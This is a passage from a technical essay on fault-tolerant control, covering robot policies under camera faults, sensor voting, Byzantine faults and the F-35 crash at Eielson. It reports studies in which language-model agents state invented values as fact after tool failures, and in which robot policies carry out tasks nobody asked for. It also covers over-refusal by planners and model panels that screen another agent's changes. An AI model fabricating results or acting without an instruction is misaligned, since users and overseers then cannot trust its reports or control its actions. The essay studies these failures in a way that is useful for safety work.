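Suh, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blackout vs. Freeze*, tested two of them, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T, on simulated tabletop tasks. The robot had one camera facing the scene and one on its wrist. The researchers either blacked out one camera or froze it, so that it kept sending the picture from the moment the fault began. Both policies normally succeeded in about 95 percent of attempts or more. Blacking out the scene camera reduced success to 28.9 percent for π0.5 and 51.6 percent for GR00T, and blacking out the wrist camera reduced it to 13.1 and 12.2 percent. Freezing reduced success further, to between 5.8 and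 9.3 percent for the scene camera and at most 3.6 percent for the wrist camera.

A frozen wrist-camera image also led to potentially more damaging failures than a black one. On one set of tasks with the fault present from the start, π0.5 succeeded in 21.3 percent of runs with a black image and none with a frozen one. Its arm shoved another object by more than two centimetres in 5.3 percent of the black-image runs and 42.7 percent of the frozen ones. It pressed on something with a sustained force above 100 newtons in none of the black-image runs and 36 percent of the frozen ones. GR00T's arm broke a joint speed limit in 3.3 percent of runs with a black wrist-camera image and 82 percent with a frozen one.

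Freezing a camera image is like holding the last good value of a number, and the commands changed over time as one would expect with a held value. When the wrist camera was frozen, the commands were almost identical to normal ones for the first 20 steps, or one second, but bore almost no relation to them between steps 50 and 79. This is probably because the picture shows an arm that hasn't moved, so the policy keeps commanding the movement that should already have happened.

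Freezing sometimes does less harm than blackout. When the wrist camera failed after the gripper had closed, the robots dropped objects more often under blackout. The difference was small (4.0 versus 2.0 percent for π0.5) when the policy also received *proprioception*, the arm's own readings of its position. Without those readings, π0.5 dropped the object in 28.7 percent of blackout runs and GR00T in 42.7 percent.

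Suh and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on a real arm that had to put a block in a bowl, with ten trials per condition. π0.5 succeeded ten times with working cameras, nine times with the scene camera black, five times with it frozen, and never with a wrist-camera fault. In two of the nine successes, the arm touched something it shouldn't have. In simulation the joints ran close to their limits, but they did not do so consistently on the real arm, so the simulated joint-movement figures should be treated with some caution.

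The team tried two repairs. Retraining π0.5 with a black frame in 20 percent of the samples raised success with a frozen scene camera from 2.7 to 53 percent, although the training had included no frozen images. The second repair replaced the faulty camera's internal representation with an average over normal training images. When the scene camera was blacked out, this raised success from 22.7 to 64.7 percent, but it also doubled the share of runs in which the arm disturbed other objects, from 6.7 to 13.3 percent. Suh and colleagues suggest that a black image makes the policy move less, whereas the policy treats the average as a real observation and acts on it.

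Some bad inputs do no harm. In *Alpha* (2026), a set of fault experiments on robots directed by language models, the position data were up to half a second old and put a block 2.5 centimetres from its true position. The robot still picked up the block in all 15 trials because its gripper opened to eight centimetres, which left room for an error of about 3.5 centimetres. The experiments were set to delay the data by up to 1.5 seconds, but the buffer held only half a second of data, so they don't show how long a delay would have made the robot miss.

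Robustness to one disturbance also doesn't predict robustness to another. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), sensor noise lowered the success rate of a small policy called w²VLA by 0.5 percentage points, while moving the camera lowered it by 78.8 points. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) moved the target object a short way and put a different object in its old place. Success dropped severely because the policies tended to rely on the familiar layout. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) tested fourteen policies by changing their surroundings or sensors halfway through a task. Running the policy more often, so that it received new images sooner, still left large losses in success, and cleaning up noisy images recovered only part of the success lost to noise.

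### Robots with empty or impossible instructions

The instruction is also an input, and it can be missing or meaningless. A speech recogniser may drop a sentence or pick up a nearby conversation. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave six policies an empty instruction in 200 starting positions of a simulated kitchen. The right response was to stay still. All six moved the arm every time, and five of them completed an unrequested task in 30.5 to 94 percent of runs. The instructions "Do something" and "xxx" made the arm move just as reliably.

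The two GR00T versions also received instructions such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red". They never held still, and they completed an unrequested task in 61 and 73 percent of runs. When the instruction named a different feasible task, they carried it out in 92 and 96 percent of runs, so the wording determined which task the robot performed but not whether it started. Jang and colleagues trace this to the training data, in which every instruction comes with a demonstrated movement. Some developers also delete the moments when the demonstration robot stands still.

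The researchers began each instruction with a warning to stay still unless there was a task, but this stopped none of the six policies from performing unrequested tasks. Three performed more of them, and one policy's success on ordinary instructions fell from 75.5 to 1 percent. The policies treated the warning as more text for choosing a task. In *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026), similar policies kept heading for the original target after a condition of the task no longer held, and explicit instructions to check such conditions did not consistently prevent this.

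Retraining was partly successful. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned GR00T with 15 percent of the instructions replaced by empty, vague or random text, and with holding still as the correct response to that text. The three resulting policies completed no task in 1,800 runs with such text, although two of the policies often let the arm drift by five centimetres or more. When asked to handle an object that wasn't there, all three still moved every time and completed some other task in 66 to 70 percent of runs. They had learned to recognise text that wasn't an instruction, but not to recognise instructions the robot couldn't carry out.

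Planners, which read an instruction and a picture and write out steps for another program to carry out, behave somewhat better. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) presents 6,069 instructions that a robot should decline, based on 1,250 real images. Some mention a missing object, and others demand something physically impossible, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, declined 39 percent of them, and Google's robotics planner, Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, declined 16.5 percent. Better prompts raised the robotics planner's rate to 93.6 percent. A warning in the prompt can evidently work on a model that reasons in words, though it fails on one that turns words directly into movement.

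A planner that refused everything would score 100 percent on those 6,069 instructions, so evaluations should also report how often the same planner refuses sensible requests. In *VLN-NF* (2026), a navigation test with instructions to find objects that don't exist, giving the agent a "not found" action could make it give up too early on objects that do exist. *RationalVLA* (2025) describes a policy trained on over 14,000 samples that included both sensible and defective instructions. The policy rejected defective instructions while staying competitive on standard tasks.

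### Language-model agents and broken tool results

Language-model agents receive much of their information from tools, and three studies from autumn 2026 broke the tools on purpose.

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values that only a tool could supply, such as an account balance, and made every tool call return something unusable. With a typical business prompt, 14.1 percent of the answers were dishonest. In nearly all of these, the model stated a value that the tool had not supplied, and in a few it blamed an invented rule. The rate depended on whether the tool reported the failure. No answers were dishonest when the tool returned "status: error", but 45.3 percent were when it returned "status: ok" with the value blacked out. The rate was 23.3 percent for corrupted values and 8.1 percent for empty results.

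Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested four agents on longer tasks with real files and databases. Of 2,100 runs with a planted fault, 17.3 percent ended in a wrong answer stated as fact, ranging from 5.5 percent for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9 percent for a small Llama model. The rate was highest with incomplete data, at 38.3 percent. One agent received half the rows, added them correctly and reported total revenue of $32,000 when the answer was $48,750. With malformed output, the rate was 16.4 percent. A separate experiment varied only the content of the bad result. Partial data produced wrong answers in 35.2 percent of runs, an empty result in 19.8 percent and an open refusal in 16 percent.

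Kraishan's *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks, with at most one planted fault per run. The quiet fault replaced a correct result with a plausible wrong one, for instance by changing a number by 20 to 60 percent. The agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3 percent of runs and a plausible wrong value in 58.8 percent. They also reported a problem in 26.8 percent of runs without a planted fault. Some of those reports were justified, because the test environments produce errors of their own.

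| Study | What the researchers counted | Open error | Bad result that looked normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sethi and colleagues | Dishonest answers | 0% | 3.5–45.3% |
| Kaynar and colleagues | Wrong answers stated as fact | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Kraishan | Runs in which the agent treated the result as a problem | 91.3% | 58.8% |

Truncated data were the most dangerous kind in Kaynar and colleagues' study but among the least dangerous in Sethi and colleagues' (3.5 percent), because the studies cut different things. Sethi and colleagues cut the result off before the requested value, which left an obvious gap. A table cut in half still gives a total, so the missing data is harder to notice.

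The same distinction explains why some prompts helped and others didn't. An instruction to report missing data helps only if the agent has some sign that data are missing. When Sethi and colleagues required the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer, dishonest answers fell from 14.1 to 0.87 percent. But every tool result in their benchmark was unusable, so it doesn't measure how often the status line would make a model report a failure when the tool had worked. Kaynar and colleagues told their agents never to invent a value, which helped with open errors but not with partial data (38 percent before, 40 percent after). In Kraishan's tests, a prompt line asking the agent to check every result made no difference to detection.

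Checking the answer afterwards also misses many errors caused by partial data. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor, built partly from ordinary code, that looked for the answer's figures in the tool results and recalculated totals. It cut wrong answers stated as fact from 17.3 to 10.8 percent overall, but only from 38.3 to 32.1 percent for partial data, because a total calculated from incomplete rows still matches the tool results that contain those rows.

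It is less clear whether longer reasoning helps. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from reasoning in writing before each step, the share of confident wrong answers rose by 8.3 percentage points. But Kraishan found that reasoning models treated faults as problems 9.3 points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts. These results can both be true, because the first study changed how the same agents worked and counted final answers, while the second compared different models and counted their reactions to faults.

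In a control system, the software around the agent should turn silent failures into explicit errors before the agent receives them. If a database query returns 40 of 80 rows, the software should check the count against the expected number and send an error. Sethi and colleagues propose this as future work, so the benefit is still a prediction, but all three sets of results suggest it would help.

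### How readily models guess

None of those three studies used the strongest models of late 2026. Stronger models have been tested on a related question, whether they guess when they don't know a fact. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* has 6,000 questions in six fields, and models may decline to answer. When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. On a later, undated list from Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67 percent, and a net score of 43. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which fits the firm's description, the model answered about 24 percent of the questions wrongly and declined no more than about 9 percent, so it guessed on most of the questions it could not answer correctly.

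A model that rarely guesses isn't necessarily good, though. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, has the lowest "hallucination rate" on the same list, at 1 percent. A model can reach that rate by declining nearly every question it can't answer correctly, even if it can answer very few.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested models' consistency on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of 18 models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, but the average was 85.8 percent when they had to answer correctly on every repeated try and every close variant of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

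Neither test involves sensors, actuators, deadlines or consequences for wrong answers, as a control system would. But the tests do show that even a highly capable model can't be assumed to abstain reliably when it lacks the information to answer, or to be right on the tenth try because it was right on the first nine.

### Four ways to detect an unfamiliar input

A separate detector might catch a strange input if the agent's own output can't be trusted to reveal it. The detector scores each input for strangeness and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Common designs differ in how they compute the score.

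*Distance* detectors measure how far an input lies from the training data, taking account of how the measurements normally vary together. For two measurements expressed in standard deviations from their averages, a and b, with correlation r, the squared distance is

d² = (a² − 2rab + b²) ÷ (1 − r²).

Suppose shaft speed and fuel flow have a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, the Mahalanobis distance d is about 2.1, which is unremarkable. If speed is two above average and flow is two below, d is about 8.9. Range checks would accept all four values, so this detector catches some odd combinations that they miss. With images, engineers usually compare the network's internal values instead of raw pixels, which are a poor guide to content. But those values keep mainly what was useful in training, so a strange image can end up close to a familiar one.

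*Ensemble disagreement* uses several networks trained from different random starting points. Training makes their outputs agree near the training data but doesn't constrain them elsewhere, as with the two networks that agreed for inputs up to 10 but were 40 apart at an input of 30. A large spread in their outputs is a warning that the input may be unfamiliar. But networks with the same design and training data can all be wrong in the same way, a common-cause failure, and five networks need about five times the computing power of one.

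Jang and colleagues built a similar method for their robot policies that takes little computation. Before the first movement, their gate runs the policy twice, with the real instruction and with an empty one. If the two planned movements differ by no more than random variation would explain (the 95th percentile of differences between repeated runs), the instruction has evidently had no effect and the gate holds the arm still. For five of the six policies, it stopped 96 to 100 percent of runs with empty, vague or nonsense text and blocked at most 5 percent of proper instructions. For π0.5, it let through 34 percent of the "xxx" runs and blocked 22 percent of proper instructions. Anyone using such a gate therefore has to test it on their particular policy.

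*Reconstruction error* measures how poorly a network copies an input after being trained to compress and rebuild its inputs. The network learns to rebuild data like its training data, so a poor copy suggests that the input is unfamiliar. This method can miss strange inputs that are easy to copy, such as a plain black picture. Hein and colleagues mention a similar weakness in the related *generative* models, which estimate how probable an input is. Other researchers had found that these models rated images from quite different datasets as highly probable.

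*Conformal prediction* can set the threshold for any of these scores. The designer computes the score for, say, 999 ordinary inputs that were not used in training, sorts the scores, and takes the 990th as the threshold. A new ordinary input then exceeds it with a probability of at most 1 percent. (The more familiar form of the method uses the same ranking to put a margin around a prediction, and a very wide margin is a reason to abstain.) This guarantee holds for any network, but only if the new input comes from the same source as the 999. Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos (2026) point out in *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* that a change of operating conditions can break this requirement, for example when a car goes from a dry road to a slippery one. The guarantee also covers only false alarms, so the detector may still miss many bad inputs.

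Spotorno and colleagues add that a high score doesn't identify its cause, because a broken sensor, a gust of wind and a poor model can all produce the same mismatch. They propose combining the size of the mismatch with its duration and the system's uncertainty about which of its models applies. This seems sensible, but they have not yet tested the design.

A detector that checks one image at a time can't catch a frozen camera, because the frozen image is a normal one, probably close to many in the training data. Yet frozen images degraded π0.5 and GR00T more than black images, which a distance detector would probably notice. Detecting a frozen camera requires a comparison over time or between sensors. Suh and colleagues cite ActFovea, a 2026 system that compares the images with the arm's position and commands and can trigger a safe stop when an old image keeps repeating.

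### The cost rule for abstention

*Abstention* means declining to give an output that there is reason to distrust. Whether it is the right choice depends on what it costs. Let p be the probability that the agent's action is wrong, W the cost of a wrong action and A the cost of abstaining, and let a right action cost nothing. Acting then costs pW on average and abstaining costs A. Abstaining is cheaper when pW is greater than A, that is, when

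p > A ÷ W.

Suppose a wrong action by a driverless car causes a collision, with a loss of 1,000. If stopping on an empty street has a loss of 1 from the delay, the car should stop whenever p, the probability that its action is wrong, exceeds 0.1 percent. If stopping on a motorway also has a 5 percent chance of causing an equally bad collision, its expected loss is 1 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 51, and the threshold rises to 5.1 percent. A 1 percent chance of error therefore justifies stopping on the street but not on the motorway. Where abstaining is as bad as the worst action, the threshold is 100 percent and the agent should always act. Schiaparelli's designers reasoned this way about the lander's radar.

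The scoring of AA-Omniscience implies a threshold of this kind. Artificial Analysis gives one point for a right answer, deducts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for declining, so a model should decline when its chance of being wrong is above 50%. A model tuned to that score would take far too much risk if it controlled the car on the empty street, where the threshold is 500 times lower.

The rule is only as good as the estimate of p. For the radar echo of strength 30, the classifier's own confidence implies that p is less than one in a billion, which would pass any threshold. A better estimate allows for the chance u that the input is unfamiliar:

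p = u × (error rate on unfamiliar inputs) + (1 − u) × (error rate on familiar inputs).

A detector is useful because it changes u. How much an alarm should change it is often surprising.

### Why most alarms are false

An agent might make ten decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour, with one in 10,000 of its inputs invalid. Its detector might catch 99 percent of the invalid inputs and raise a false alarm on 1 percent of the valid ones.

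| In one hour | Inputs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 3.6 | 3.6 × 99% ≈ 3.6 |
| Valid | 35,996.4 | 35,996.4 × 1% ≈ 360 |

The detector raises a false alarm every ten seconds, and only 3.6 of about 364 alarms, or 1 percent, are real. Most are false because valid inputs are so much more common than invalid ones that 1 percent of the valid inputs far outnumber nearly all of the invalid ones. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 percent to about 0.01 percent.

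An alarm raises u, the probability that an input is unfamiliar, from 0.01 percent to about 1 percent. If the driverless car's network is wrong on half of the unfamiliar inputs and 0.02 percent of the familiar ones, then p, the probability that it is wrong, is about 0.5 percent after an alarm. By the cost rule, the car should stop on the empty street and keep going on the motorway. But with 364 alarms an hour, the car would stop about every ten seconds and never reach its destination. The rule treats each decision separately and sets the cost of abstaining at 1, but that cost rises when the car stops so often. People will also learn to ignore such an alarm or switch it off.

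One remedy is to wait for several alarms in a row before acting. If false alarms were independent, two in a row would occur 3.6 times an hour and three in a row about once in 28 hours. The real improvement will be smaller, because an unusual but harmless scene lasts for many decisions and sets off the detector each time. Waiting also gives short faults time to do damage, as the spikes on Qantas flight 72 did.

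Another way to reduce false alarms is to check inputs less often. The gate of Jang and colleagues makes one decision per task, so a false-hold rate of 5 percent would needlessly hold one task in twenty, which a user might accept. At ten decisions a second, the same rate would produce 1,800 false alarms an hour. However, a gate that checks only before the first movement can't respond to an input that goes bad later.

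## Resolving contradictory inputs

A detector that checks each input separately will miss a contradiction between two readings that are each normal. To resolve it, the control system has to compare its sources and decide which to act on. Critical systems often carry several copies of the same sensor for this purpose.

### Voting, middle values and models

In *majority voting*, the system uses the value that more than half of its sources report. This is simple for a switch, which is either on or off. But two healthy thermometers rarely give exactly the same number, so voting on measurements requires a tolerance. *Formal Analysis of a Fault-Tolerant Extension of the ROSACE Flight Controller* (Bozzano, Fall and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for three sensors on a simulated airliner. If all three readings are within the tolerance of one another, the voter outputs their average. If exactly one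 pair agrees, it outputs the midpoint of that pair. If no two readings agree, it outputs the average of all three.

With a tolerance of 1°, the published rule turns readings of 2.1°, 2.3° and 50.6° into 2.2°, which is what a designer would want. It turns 2°, 9° and 50° into 20.3°, which isn't close to any of the readings. For 2.0°, 2.8° and 3.6°, it gives no answer. The middle reading agrees with both of the others, but they don't agree with each other, so none of the rule's three cases applies.

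*Middle-value selection* avoids these problems by using the middle of the three readings. In the three examples it gives 2.3°, 9° and 2.8°. One wrong reading, however far off, can't push the result outside the range of the two good ones. On Qantas flight 72, the middle of the three angle-of-attack readings would have been close to the true angle, unlike the average of two that the computers used.

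No comparison between sensors can catch every error. AP, Babu and John (2025), in *A Correct by Construction Fault Tolerant Voter for Input Selection*, worked out the limits for a voter meant for aircraft and launch vehicles. Suppose a healthy sensor can be wrong by up to 1°. Two healthy sensors can then differ by up to 2°, so only a larger difference proves a fault. Suppose one sensor reads 13° and all the others read 11°. If the true angle is 12°, every sensor is healthy. If it is 10°, the first sensor is wrong by 3° and therefore faulty. The readings are the same in both cases, so the voter can't tell whether the first sensor is faulty.

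If up to m sensors can be wrong at once without reporting a fault, the voter needs at least 2m + 1 sensors that report themselves healthy. Four sensors are too few if two can fail this way, because two could read 5° and the other two 20°, and the readings wouldn't show which pair is right.

AP and colleagues' voter uses one sensor at a time and avoids switching where it can. If the chosen sensor appears faulty for one cycle, the voter repeats its previous output and reports that value's age to the controller. It permanently removes a sensor that stays faulty for a set number of cycles. If it can't identify any sensor as healthy, it marks its state as unidentifiable and repeats the old value for a limited time, in case the fault passes.

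Both voting and middle-value selection fail when two of three sensors go wrong in the same way, because the two wrong sensors outvote the good one. *Model-based comparison*, the same check against physics that can screen a single sensor, can still help. In steady flight without wind,

angle of attack = pitch angle − climb angle, where sin(climb angle) = climb rate ÷ speed.

An aircraft flying at 200 metres per second and climbing at 10.5 metres per second has a climb angle of 3°. If its nose points 5° upwards, its angle of attack is the difference, 2°. If its three angle-of-attack sensors read 12°, 12° and 2°, a majority vote gives 12°, but this calculation supports the third sensor.

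Wind complicates the calculation, since a vertical gust of 7 metres per second would change the angle of attack by about 2° at that speed. *Robust Air Data Sensor Fault Diagnosis With Enhanced Fault Sensitivity* (2016) therefore adds wind to the model. It also leaves out all other air data, because whatever disturbs the angle-of-attack sensors may also disturb those data. A related paper, *Implementation of real-time moving horizon estimation* (2016), sets out eight flight scenarios for testing this approach. In each scenario, two of three sensors fail at the same time.

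### Sources that send different values to different receivers

These methods assume that every computer receives the same readings. A damaged part can break that assumption by sending different values to different computers. Engineers call this a *Byzantine fault*, after a story in Lamport, Shostak and Pease's *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). In the story, several generals have surrounded a city and must agree by messenger whether to attack or retreat, but some of them may be traitors.

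Suppose there are three generals, a commander and two lieutenants. The commander sends an order to each lieutenant, and the lieutenants then tell each other what they received. Lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander and hears from Lieutenant 2 that the order was "retreat". If Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, Lieutenant 1 must attack, because loyal lieutenants have to obey a loyal commander. But the commander may be the traitor and may have sent "retreat" to Lieutenant 2. Lieutenant 1 has the same two messages in both cases, so he must attack in both. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat if the commander sent him "retreat", so the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things when the commander is the traitor.

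Adding a fourth general solves the problem. The commander sends an order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant passes it on to the other two, and each follows the majority of the three values he has received. If one lieutenant is a traitor, each loyal lieutenant has two true copies of the order and at most one false one. If the commander is the traitor and sends three different values, all three lieutenants end up with the same three values. They apply the same rule, so they reach the same decision, though it may be a bad one.

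In general, tolerating f such faults requires at least 3f + 1 participants. To prove this, Lamport and colleagues assume that 3f are enough. They divide the participants into three groups of f and have each of three generals simulate one group. A single traitor then corrupts at most f participants, which the scheme is assumed to tolerate. Three generals could therefore cope with one traitor, which is impossible.

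The result holds when senders can falsify messages freely. It also assumes that messages arrive unaltered, that receivers know who sent them, and that receivers notice when one is missing. Under these conditions, settling for approximate agreement doesn't reduce the number of generals needed. If the generals can sign their orders with signatures that can't be forged, a lieutenant can no longer misreport the commander's order, and the loyal generals can reach agreement despite any number of traitors.

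The number of messages needed rises quickly with the number of faults, f. For one sender's value, Lamport and colleagues' method for unsigned messages takes 9 messages with four participants and one fault, but 156 with seven participants and two faults. Loveless, Dreslinski and colleagues point out in *IGOR* that existing methods also delay every command, because they make computers agree on the sensor data before they calculate anything.

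Byzantine faults occur in real hardware. NASA's *Test Stories* describes one that stopped a countdown on 13 May 2008, during preparations for space shuttle mission STS-124. Four computers received data from a shared unit over a data bus. A crack in one of the unit's diodes weakened some of its electrical pulses. The receiver in computer 4 was apparently the least sensitive, so it missed pulses that the others still detected, and computer 4 disagreed with the other three. Three seconds later, computer 2 disagreed as well. During troubleshooting, the remaining two also disagreed with each other, so no two of the four agreed, even though none of them was faulty. According to NASA, four computers would have been enough to tolerate the fault if the fault-handling software had been designed correctly.

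Copies of a middle-value selector can also disagree when nothing has failed. NASA describes a common design in which each selector compares the inputs with its own previous output and replaces any input that differs by more than a set limit with zero. Suppose the limit is 5 and the three inputs are about 14.9, 10 and 5.1. One computer samples the middle signal at 10.2, so it replaces the lowest input with zero and selects 10.2. Another samples it a moment later at 9.8, replaces the highest input with zero, and selects 5.1. The computers now have different outputs and may continue to disagree.

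A synopsis by RVS, a computer-safety group in Bielefeld, reports that a series of Byzantine faults almost led to the grounding of a major type of fly-by-wire airliner. The synopsis adds that engineers were slow to take these faults seriously, perhaps because the full solutions use so much computing power. A system can also lose its protection during a flight. *Distributed Fault-Tolerant Avionic Systems* (2010) explains that a four-channel system shuts down a faulty channel and continues with three, which generally can't detect a Byzantine fault.

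Learned agents would probably make such splits more common. Two copies of a perception model can receive slightly different versions of the same image, and if the image is near the boundary between "boat" and "buoy", the copies may output different labels. A designer can prevent this by having the computers agree on one image before the models process it, but this adds the delay that Loveless and colleagues describe.

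### The loss of an F-35 at Eielson

On 28 January 2025, an F-35A fighter crashed at Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska after its computers switched to the controls meant for an aircraft on the ground. The 354th Fighter Wing's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report Released for Eielson F-35 Crash* summarises the findings of the Air Force's Accident Investigation Board.

After take-off, the nose landing gear failed to retract properly because water in its hydraulic fluid had frozen. When the pilot lowered the gear again, the nose wheel stayed turned to one side, which made landing dangerous. The pilot ran through several checklists and spent about 50 minutes on a conference call with five engineers from Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's manufacturer. The pilot also tried to straighten the wheel with two touch-and-go landings, in which the wheels touch the runway and the aircraft takes off again,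 but neither worked.

An aircraft's main wheels sit on telescoping struts, which shorten under its weight and extend when it leaves the ground. During the attempts to straighten the nose wheel, ice formed inside the F-35's main struts and kept them from extending fully. The aircraft had five weight-on-wheels sensors, and three were enough to select its *control law*, the rules by which the computers turn the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. Some of the sensors had already registered faults before the pilot lost control. According to the 354th Fighter Wing, all the "valid" sensors then indicated that the aircraft was on the ground, which suggests that the computers were excluding any marked as faulty.

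The computers selected the on-ground control law while the jet was flying, and the jet became uncontrollable. The pilot ejected with minor injuries. The crash destroyed the aircraft, a loss of $196.5 million.

Nine months earlier, in April 2024, Lockheed Martin had warned in a maintenance newsletter that extreme cold could affect the weight-on-wheels sensors and make the aircraft hard to control. Nobody helping the pilot on the call used the newsletter. The board concluded that if they had, they would probably have advised a full-stop landing or a planned ejection instead of the second touch-and-go.

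The sensors that gave the wrong majority reading may have been working perfectly, because the struts they measured really were compressed. The designers had included spare sensors in case a switch failed, but every spare relied on the same assumption that a compressed strut means a wheel on the ground.

Other measurements could have contradicted the vote:

| Measurement | Rolling on the runway | Climbing after a touch-and-go | Could it have exposed the error? |
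|---|---|---|---|
| Airspeed | Up to take-off speed | Take-off speed or more | Only well above take-off speed |
| Height above the ground | About zero | Rising | Yes |
| Climb rate | About zero | Positive | Yes, while climbing |
| Wheel speed | Matches ground speed | Falls after lift-off | Yes, once the wheels slow down |

Height and climb rate would have been better evidence than airspeed of whether the jet was flying, because a jet also moves fast just before take-off. But any of these measurements can be wrong. Air Combat Command attributed the loss of another F-35A, at Hill Air Force Base in Utah, to erroneous air data after the jet flew through turbulence from the aircraft ahead.

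An aircraft that keeps its flight control law for a second too long after landing probably needs more runway, but one that switches to its ground law in the air can crash. False landing detections have contributed to crashes of the British Watchkeeper drone. The software should therefore require more evidence to select the ground law than to return to the flight law. This adds almost no delay in a normal landing, because the strut, height and climb rate readings all agree.

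### How a shared cause defeats a vote

The Eielson vote would look very safe on paper to someone who treated the sensors as independent. Suppose each of five sensors is wrong with probability p. At least three of them are wrong with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

The 10 is the number of ways to choose three sensors out of five. If each sensor is wrong 1 percent of the time, the result is 0.00000985, or about once in 100,000 cases.

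Now suppose that 5 percent of each sensor's failures come from a cause that affects all five at once, such as ice. The probability of a shared failure is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. The other 95 percent of failures are still independent and produce a false majority with a probability of about 0.000008. The total is 0.000508, about 50 times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause.

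| Number of sensors | False majority if failures are independent | False majority if 5% of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 1,300 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 7 | 1 in 2.9 million | 1 in 2,000 |

Going from five sensors to seven makes the independent system about 30 times safer but barely helps the system whose sensors can fail together. Adding a different kind of sensor helps that system far more. If the software also requires a height reading near zero, and that reading is falsely near zero in 1 percent of cases for unrelated reasons, the probability of a false landing detection falls from 0.000508 to about 0.000005, or once in 200,000 cases. However, a height sensor stuck at a high value would then keep the aircraft in its flight law after a real landing.

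*Voting Framework for Distributed Real-Time Ethernet based Dependable and Safe Systems* (2020) calls it a "silent assumption" that the sensors in a vote are all of the same kind, and notes that using different kinds can greatly increase confidence in some applications. The calculation shows why, but its 5 percent is only an example, and designers rarely know the real figure because shared failures are too rare to count in tests.

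The calculation also assumes that the wrong sensors agree with one another. Wrong switches always agree, because a switch has only one wrong position. Three thermometers with independent faults would probably give three different wrong temperatures, and a voter could at least detect the disagreement. Votes between two options are therefore the most vulnerable to false majorities.

### Votes among learned models

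Several learned models can vote as several sensors do, and the same calculation applies. Five copies of one network give the same output when they receive the same input, so a vote among them protects only against faults in the computers that run them. A vote can catch the network's own mistakes only if the models make different mistakes.

Language models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. Models with the same developer or design had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers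 and designs differed. A designer who chooses the most accurate models for the panel, as most naturally would, is therefore likely to get models that make many of the same mistakes.

He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, measure shared failure with a correlation ρ, which is 0 when two models fail independently and 1 when they always fail together. If each model is wrong with probability p, then both are wrong with probability

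p² + ρp(1 − p).

With p = 10 percent, that is 1 percent at ρ = 0, 5.5 percent at ρ = 0.5 and 10 percent at ρ = 1.

A simple way to analyze a vote among several models is to assume that they are all right or all wrong together in a fraction ρ of cases and err independently in the rest. If three models are each wrong 10 percent of the time, the majority is wrong in 2.8 percent of cases at ρ = 0 and 6.4 percent at ρ = 0.5. At ρ = 0.5, adding more models cannot reduce the rate below 5 percent.

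He and Yu tested a panel of language models that approves or rejects changes proposed by another agent, which manages cloud computers. In one example, the agent tries to fix a slow database connection by opening the database to the whole internet. The change is well formed and the agent has permission to make it, so ordinary checks let it through. The panel must include different model families and roles, such as security auditor and database administrator. The system gives more weight to models with a better record, and some roles can veto a change. It treats models from the same family as highly correlated, up to ρ = 1, unless evidence shows otherwise.

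In 500 invented scenarios, some held back for the final test, a single model approved 18.5 percent of unsafe changes and the panel approved 0.3 percent. These figures exclude ambiguous scenarios, where a panel might be needed most. A simple majority of five fully independent models, each wrong 18.5 percent of the time, would still approve 4.7 percent of unsafe changes, so the panel's stricter approval rules and vetoes probably account for much of the improvement. A panel that vetoes readily will also block some safe changes.

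The panel added a median delay of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the level of risk. That is acceptable for a firewall setting but far too long for a controller that makes ten decisions a second.

A panel is also vulnerable to bad evidence, whichever models it includes, because all its members receive the same inputs. Given half of a table, five excellent models will give the same wrong total. He and Yu list stale measurements and tampered data among the threats to their system, and either would affect every member of the panel at once, as the ice affected the F-35's sensors.

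Combining a learned model with a very different method is more promising. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a driverless car that runs a learned perception system alongside a conventional obstacle detector. The detector groups points from a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Engineers can calculate how tall an object at a given distance must be to guarantee that the detector finds it. The two methods are unlikely to share a blind spot caused by training data, because only the perception system is trained on data. A dirty lidar could still cause errors in both if both rely on it.

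Two sources can't form a majority when they disagree, so the designer has to decide in advance which one prevails. In this car, the conventional detector prevails. If it finds an obstacle that the learned system has missed, the car must avoid that obstacle.

### Contradictory instructions

Instructions can also conflict. An operator may order something that a standing rule forbids, or a command may make no sense given a sensor reading. Voting helps little in these cases because repeating an order doesn't make it more legitimate.

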